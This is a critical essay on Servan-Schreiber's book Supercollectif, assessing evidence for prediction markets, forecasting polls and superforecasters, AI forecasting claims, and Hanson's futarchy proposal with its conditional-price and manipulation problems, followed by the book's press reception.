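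The market beat the simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the cautious averages further from 50%. Trading is one way to give good forecasters more weight, and a formula can do it at least as well. So Servan-Schreiber's advice to use bets for forecasting holds only if betting includes scored contests, as it does in his loose use of the word.

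The tournaments also identified the superforecasters, roughly the top 2% of the volunteers. Servan-Schreiber says they differ from others more in how they think than in what they know, and that above all they enjoy hearing why they are wrong. Their success reflected more than luck. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which studied three seasons of the tournaments, found that markets and polls were equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and that the people who earned the most in a market could be expected to keep doing well in a poll.

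Servan-Schreiber says that the superforecasters were 30% better than the CIA's professional analysts, but the figure is disputed. It comes from a comparison with an internal market where intelligence analysts traded, and nobody knows how well those prices reflected what the agencies' best specialists believed. The two sides also used different methods of combining forecasts, which can change accuracy even when the forecasters are equally good, as the experiment with markets and polls showed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a superforecaster beats an analyst by 30%, though it is still impressive that amateurs without secret information beat a market of people who had it.

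Servan-Schreiber has corrected a similar exaggeration. An INSEAD Knowledge article reported that the top 2% of forecasters could beat the market by a wide margin, and he commented that this misread the research. He wrote that a market of the top 2% could beat a market of less skilled people, and that competitive forecasting had identified the top 2% in the first place.

### How good are the forecasts?

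Hypermind's preferred evidence is its calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In a well-calibrated market, events priced at 30% happen about 30% of the time. With prices grouped in five-point steps, Servan-Schreiber found an average gap of just under one percentage point between the prices and the actual frequencies, over 981,180 trades in 1,141 markets between May 2014 and July 2026.

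Good calibration is common in prediction markets. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* that Dickerson and colleagues found it across about a million questions on four platforms. But *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket tend to be too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply.

Calibration is also a weak measure of skill. In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) gives the example of a market that assigns every sports team a 50% chance in every game. Leaving draws aside, half of all teams win, so this market would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A skilled forecaster must also move away from 50% in the right direction.

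The Brier score measures both. On questions with two possible outcomes, Hypermind averaged about 0.125, half the score from always saying 50%. Always giving 65% to the outcome that occurred would earn roughly the same score. This shows skill, though always saying 50% is an easy baseline to beat.

Servan-Schreiber also compared Hypermind with a hypothetical forecaster who is always certain that the answer to a yes-or-no question will be "no". This forecaster was right on 62% of the questions but scored about 0.38, far worse than chance, because the scoring heavily penalizes certainty when it is wrong. Servan-Schreiber takes this as proof that Hypermind's questions were hard. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who gives "no" a 62% probability each time, which would score about 0.24. Hypermind scored 0.11 on the same questions, so his conclusion still holds. A customer would learn more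 from seeing the same questions run on rival platforms at the same time, but he could not run that test.

Some evidence also comes from companies. Researchers at Hewlett-Packard had employees trade on future product sales, and the resulting forecasts systematically beat the official ones. Servan-Schreiber says that employees' bets are more accurate than a firm's usual methods in 70% of cases, but he has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells prediction market systems.

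Public markets do badly on some important subjects. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* notes that a story must already be big before it attracts enough traders, and that health and climate questions have done poorly. An organisation that wants forecasts on such questions has to recruit the forecasters itself, as Johns Hopkins University did for infectious diseases in 2019 and 2020. Tara Kirk Sell led the university team that published the results with Servan-Schreiber in 2021.

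The contest, which included the COVID-19 forecast of March 2020, ran for 15 months and had about 60 questions. It covered 19 diseases, Servan-Schreiber said in ActuIA's *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*. By his account, most participants did no better than random guessing, and many did worse. Only 1% beat the simple average of everybody's forecasts, and nobody beat a weighted average that favoured recent forecasts and people who had done well on earlier questions.

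This is probably the best case for the book's central idea. Beating 99% of the participants is much more than the diversity theorem guarantees, so the participants must have erred in many different directions. It is less clear how useful the forecasts were to a health official, since a forecast could beat people who mostly do no better than chance and still be far off.

Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated some of the progress in artificial intelligence. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned them to predict how AI systems would score on four standard tests in the following years. When Steinhardt reviewed the forecasts in 2022, the best score in competition mathematics was about 50%, against a forecast of about 13%. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, it was about 67%, against a forecast of 57%. The forecast for recognising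 actions in videos was close to the result, and the one for classifying images altered to fool the system was too high. Earlier in 2021 Servan-Schreiber had told ActuIA that AI forecasts best when there is plenty of relevant history, and that collective intelligence is the better guide when the world changes abruptly. Yet the crowd missed the abrupt change in mathematics. A likely reason is that the forecasters had all watched the same slow progress and expected it to continue, in which case averaging could not remove their shared error.

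### Forecasts by AI

Servan-Schreiber now thinks AI has caught up with his crowds. In November 2025 he said its forecasts were practically as good as theirs. In March 2026 he told Agenda Pública that AI had matched "a diverse crowd of smart humans", would overtake it within six months to a year, and would be significantly better within two years. He thought superforecasters might keep their lead for another year or two.

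Servan-Schreiber's claim is plausible, and it is unusual for someone to say that a machine can do what his company spent 25 years building. However, he also sells such a machine, The Forecasting Machine, which Hypermind has been developing since 2024. He told Agenda Pública that it was about 100 times faster than people but gave no figure for its accuracy. A proper test would put the same questions to people and the machine before anyone knows the answers, because an AI system trained later may have read about the outcome.

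Servan-Schreiber's own recipe also suggests checking whether AI forecasts are diverse enough. He describes AI as "collective intelligence in a box", since it learns from what huge numbers of people have written. But forecasts from one model share the same training, and probably many of the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may be much less diverse than forecasts from a thousand people.

Servan-Schreiber would let AI do a company's horizon scanning, but he wants people to keep forecasting for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. He argues that thinking about the future makes them smarter about the present, and that somebody still has to organise them into movements. His example is Glimt, a forecasting contest that Sweden runs as part of its aid to Ukraine. Ukrainian analysts pose the questions, such as how many towns Russia will take in a year or how many countries will stop buying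 its oil. About 20,000 volunteers answer on a platform that Hypermind built, and Sweden sends the combined forecasts to the Ukrainians every week.

By November 2025, Glimt had been right on 76% of 55 resolved questions. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the answers were obvious, or how the Ukrainian analysts' own forecasts did on the same questions. But Servan-Schreiber told Agenda Pública that the point of Glimt is to keep Europeans informed and engaged, which a success rate can't measure. Measuring that would require finding out whether the volunteers know or care more about the war than they would have without the contest.

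## The proposal for democracy, and how the book was received

The last chapter of *Supercollectif* applies collective forecasting to government. Its main idea comes from the American economist Robin Hanson, who proposes that citizens vote on goals and bet on which policy is most likely to reach them. When a member of the 2025 audience asked how a democracy could combine the opinions of its many groups, Servan-Schreiber referred him to this chapter. He added that its principles look a little futuristic and that he had little hope of seeing them in use today.

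### Voting on goals, betting on policies

Hanson calls his scheme futarchy. He explains in *Futarchy* that many countries stay poor because they adopt bad policies, even though some people understood beforehand why the policies were bad. Putting those people in charge would be risky, since they might govern for their own benefit. He would instead have elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and speculators bet on how each proposal would affect it. If the bets clearly indicated that a proposal would raise welfare, it would become law.

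In the 2025 talk, Servan-Schreiber used French pension reform as an example. He starts from a goal he thinks everyone shares, a lasting pension system based on a contract between generations. People disagree about how to get there. Some want a points-based system, others want to raise the retirement age, and others want no reform. The government would ask citizens how much they would bet that each option will reach the goal, rather than which one they prefer.

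Betting on a policy that the government may never adopt requires a rule that refunds the bet if the policy isn't adopted. Hanson calls this a called-off bet. Suppose Claire pays 60 for a contract on the points system. If the government adopts that system, she gets 100 if the pension system reaches the goal and nothing if it doesn't. If the government raises the retirement age instead, she gets her 60 back. She therefore only has to consider how likely success is under the points system. With one such market for each reform, the prices give a probability of success for each.

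In Servan-Schreiber's example, the crowd gives one policy a 75% chance of reaching the goal and another a 50% chance. The government announces these figures and follows the first policy. He expects the bets to make citizens think about the common good, to give the decision legitimacy, and to let the government use what people know from their own experience. He suggested calling this system "prédictocratie", or predictocracy.

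The government still decides in this version, whereas under Hanson's rule the market's result would become law. Servan-Schreiber told the same audience that collective intelligence should inform decision-makers, not replace them. He also wants everyone to bet, partly because people accept decisions they took part in, while Hanson is happy for people who know little to stay out of the market, or to lose their money and leave. But a skilled few do most to make market prices accurate, so someone who has to work two years longer may not feel bound by the result, even if anyone was free to bet.

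The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz had already given the word predictocracy another meaning in a 2008 book, where it refers to a system in which markets predict whether decision-makers will later approve of a policy. This avoids having to define national welfare, because the decision-makers can use their own intuition when they judge the policy. Hanson objects in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* that such a market would forecast voters' illusions, since people can misjudge a policy afterwards nearly as easily as beforehand.

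In November 2019 *L'Express* reported that Servan-Schreiber was also calling for a looser system, an "open démocratie" in which elected representatives would channel the collective intelligence of their voters and stay in direct and permanent contact with them. The article, reprinted in the CNFPT dossier, presents this as an answer to citizens' distrust of the representative system. It also quotes the philosopher Luc Ferry, who had rejected the yellow vest protesters' demand for citizen-initiated referendums because he thought such votes would become a contest in demagogy. Because open democracy doesn't require betting, it would be easier to introduce than predictocracy, but it lacks the objective rule for combining opinions that Servan-Schreiber says the National Assembly needs.

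### Agreeing on the goal

The pension example looks easy because the goal is vague. Before anyone can bet, somebody has to define a lasting pension system and set a date for checking whether France has one. Suppose the test is whether the system balances its books in 2045. Halving every pension would almost certainly meet that test, so the market would rightly give the policy a very high price, though few citizens would want it. To rule it out, somebody would have to add to the test how large pensions must be, how long people may have to work and who pays, which the left and the right were already arguing about.

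Hanson would leave such choices to elected representatives. He thinks GDP may already be a good enough measure of welfare, and that representatives could improve it by adding happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. He admits that an explicit measure will sometimes depart from what people would have wanted, but expects better predictions to more than make up for this. That is plausible for policies that hurt almost everybody, the problem he set out to solve, but less convincing for pensions, where much of the dispute is about who bears the cost.

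Two contributors to *Collective Wisdom*, the 2012 volume that contains Servan-Schreiber's chapter on prediction markets, questioned whether accuracy is enough to make a group wise. Jon Elster, one of the editors, argued that a group's wisdom, above all in politics, depends as much on its concern for justice and the common good as on its ability to find the right answer. According to Roussin, the philosopher Daniel Andler thought that most of the other contributors had confused wisdom with intelligence. Andler held that wisdom comes from long experience and includes the ability to look far ahead.

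Hanson's scheme partly meets Elster's objection, because citizens can express their moral concerns when they vote on the goal. But people also have moral views about the means. Someone may think it wrong to make bricklayers work until 67, however much it improves the accounts. Servan-Schreiber could answer Andler that he promises intelligence, not wisdom, but Andler's point about the long term is harder to answer. Anyone who bets on the state of pensions in 2045 has to wait about twenty years for the result. Hypermind's public market has only existed since 2014, so its good record is little evidence that it can forecast that far ahead. A bet on the accounts in three years' time would be easier to settle, but it wouldn't be a bet on whether the system lasts.

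### What a conditional price means

Even with a perfect goal, the prices might not measure a policy's effect. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, argues that they show how likely success is if the government adopts the policy. The government's reasons for adopting it may also affect the result.

Suppose raising the retirement age would improve the chance of success by ten points, whatever the state of the economy:

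| Chance of reaching the goal | Higher retirement age | No reform |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | 40% | 30% |
| Normal times | 90% | 80% |

Now suppose everyone knows that the government will raise the retirement age if there is a crisis, and not otherwise. Bets on the higher age count only if a crisis comes, so their price is 40. Bets on no reform count only in normal times, so their price is 80. A minister who compared the two prices would conclude that the reform halves the chance of success, even though it always helps.

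In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that conditional estimates can differ from causal ones. But in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that this is a problem only when news arrives after traders have set the prices and then influences the decision. He would therefore announce when the decision will be made shortly beforehand and let people with inside information trade. In the pension example, traders would then already know whether there was a crisis. The prices would be 40 and 30, or 90 and 80, and would favour the reform either way. Making the decision at random would also remove the bias.

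Dynomight replies that the choice can still go wrong when market prices determine it, and gives an example with two coins. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay out on heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. A is the slightly better choice, but B is the better bet if the truth about it may come out before the market closes. Buyers of B will win if it always lands heads, because its price will rise and it will be flipped, and they will get their money back if it always lands tails, because its price will collapse. Bolton Bailey ran this experiment, revealing the truth about B a day before the close, and people bid far more for B than for A.

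Hanson agrees that such prices are misleading while the news is still to come. He proposes opening a new market just before each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options. This seems right for a decision that takes an afternoon. But a pension bill can spend months in parliament amid strikes and amendments, and the final law may not be the one people bet on. Governments are also unlikely to set the retirement age by lottery.

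Dynomight would still run more of these markets, but would treat their prices like any other correlation, as one piece of evidence to consider sceptically. That suits Servan-Schreiber's advisory version better than Hanson's binding one. It also means a minister shouldn't present 75% against 50% as proof that the first reform would work better. Nobody could check the 50%, because the organisers cancel the bets on whatever policy the government rejects.

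### Who could move the price?

A trade union or an employers' federation might spend heavily to make its favourite reform look promising. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long the effect of such manipulation would last. For each of 817 markets on the website Manifold, they chose at random whether to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders and more activity were harder to manipulate, as were those where people could compare the price with another platform's.

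Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their changes lasted partly because they were small enough to look plausible. A five-point change would not reverse a gap between 75% and 50%, but it could easily decide a close contest between two reforms. Hanson answers that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders, so the more someone spends on distorting a big decision, the more others can earn by correcting the price.

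That answer assumes that informed traders profit from getting the decision right. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites work by Othman and Sandholm showing that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no interest in the outcome can gain by causing a worse choice. Suppose reform A has a 75% chance of success and its price is 75, while reform B has a 70% chance but its price is 50. A trader who knows this earns nothing from B if the government adopts A, because the organisers then refund bets on B. So he buys B until its price passes 75 and the government adopts it. If he has paid 63 per contract on average, he can expect to gain 7 on each, and the country gets the worse reform. Other traders have little reason to push B back below 75, because the organisers would then refund their bets too.

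Servan-Schreiber would presumably use play money. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), he describes well-designed markets and polls with almost no money at stake as "immune to the manipulation and fraud" that have led members of Congress to demand tighter oversight. Play money removes most of the financial motive, but a pension market would attract people with a political one. Rasooly and Rozzi ran their main experiment on a site where users could only give their winnings to charity, and they still moved prices for weeks. If everyone started with the same number of points, a political party could ask its members to sign up. Hypermind's method would reduce their influence once they had been wrong often enough, but that would come too late if the bets took years to settle.

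### Trials with grants and start-ups

Cryptocurrency organisations have tried decision markets on a small scale. In spring 2025 Optimism, which runs a blockchain network, let play-money markets choose five projects to receive grants of 100,000 of its tokens, while its usual grants council chose five of its own. The aim was to increase the value of the assets users deposited in the network, according to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. Forecasters estimated how much each project would add to this value in 84 days if it received a grant.

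The market's choices grew more than the council's, but Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the difference to a single project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked just below its cut-off. A critic writing in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* adds that the market had predicted a gain of about $250 million and that the actual gain was about $30 million, mostly because the deposited assets had changed in price. The critic was not disinterested, having to present a charter and budget for the following season. One outlier among ten projects is too little evidence that the market ranked them well, although it could have done so even with forecasts about eight times too high, since a uniform exaggeration leaves the order unchanged.

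The critic also objected to the goal, since a project could attract deposits while using its grant inefficiently. Even a small organisation with a numerical target could not agree on what success meant. *Where are all the decision markets* describes another trial, MetaDAO, which governs start-ups by judging proposals by their predicted effect on the price of the start-ups' tokens. Investors in a start-up have much more in common than citizens arguing about pensions. They mostly want the same thing, so the method probably works best for groups like them.

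### How the book was received

Two of the main press pieces on *Supercollectif* appeared in *L'Express* and *Les Echos*, both founded by Servan-Schreiber's family. *L'Express* mentioned the connection in a November 2019 article that also discussed books by the biologist Joseph Henrich, the crowd researcher Mehdi Moussaïd and the futurist Jean Staune. The article is sympathetic, but it treats *Supercollectif* as part of a trend and does not examine its evidence.

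The *Les Echos* interview of May 2020 was mostly about the pandemic and working from home. In it, Servan-Schreiber argued that South Korea had handled COVID-19 best because its government trusted citizens with useful and timely information. He also called the Chinese more docile and the French more resistant to authority, and concluded that France should rely on collective intelligence. He offered no evidence for these claims about national character, and a population's obedience has little to do with whether its combined judgements are accurate.

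Both pieces were included in the 2021 examination for future library heads, who had four hours to write a synthesis of sixteen documents. Servan-Schreiber appeared alongside Aristotle, Le Bon and Christian Morel, a sociologist who studies bad group decisions. The examiners evidently considered him a useful representative of one side of the debate, though that doesn't mean they endorsed the book.

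Business and education writers were more enthusiastic. The coworking company Morning called the book "a goldmine for communities of coworkers". *L'intelligence collective, au service de l'éducation, de l'innovation et de la classe*, on the teaching website Chlorofil, credited the book with bringing collective intelligence into the news. Both recommended its ideas without testing them.

The philosopher André Comte-Sponville gave the most thoughtful response, though he was reacting to the 2025 talk and directs the institute that hosted it. He wrote that no other lecture there had astonished him as much, because it contradicted his almost instinctive dislike of groups. He thought that collective intelligence gives democracies a chance and may explain why they are often more intelligent than dictatorships, but added that the most intelligent side doesn't always win. He also accepted that a group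 is often cleverer than its cleverest member, a claim that the economists' forecasts did not support.

Shops put *Supercollectif* with titles on wellbeing, while the French defence ministry's library catalogue lists it under the Dewey number for social interaction within groups. No independent or academic reviews, sales figures or English edition could be found. The byline of Servan-Schreiber's July 2026 column credits him with *Supercollective Intelligence*, but this may only be a translation of the French title.
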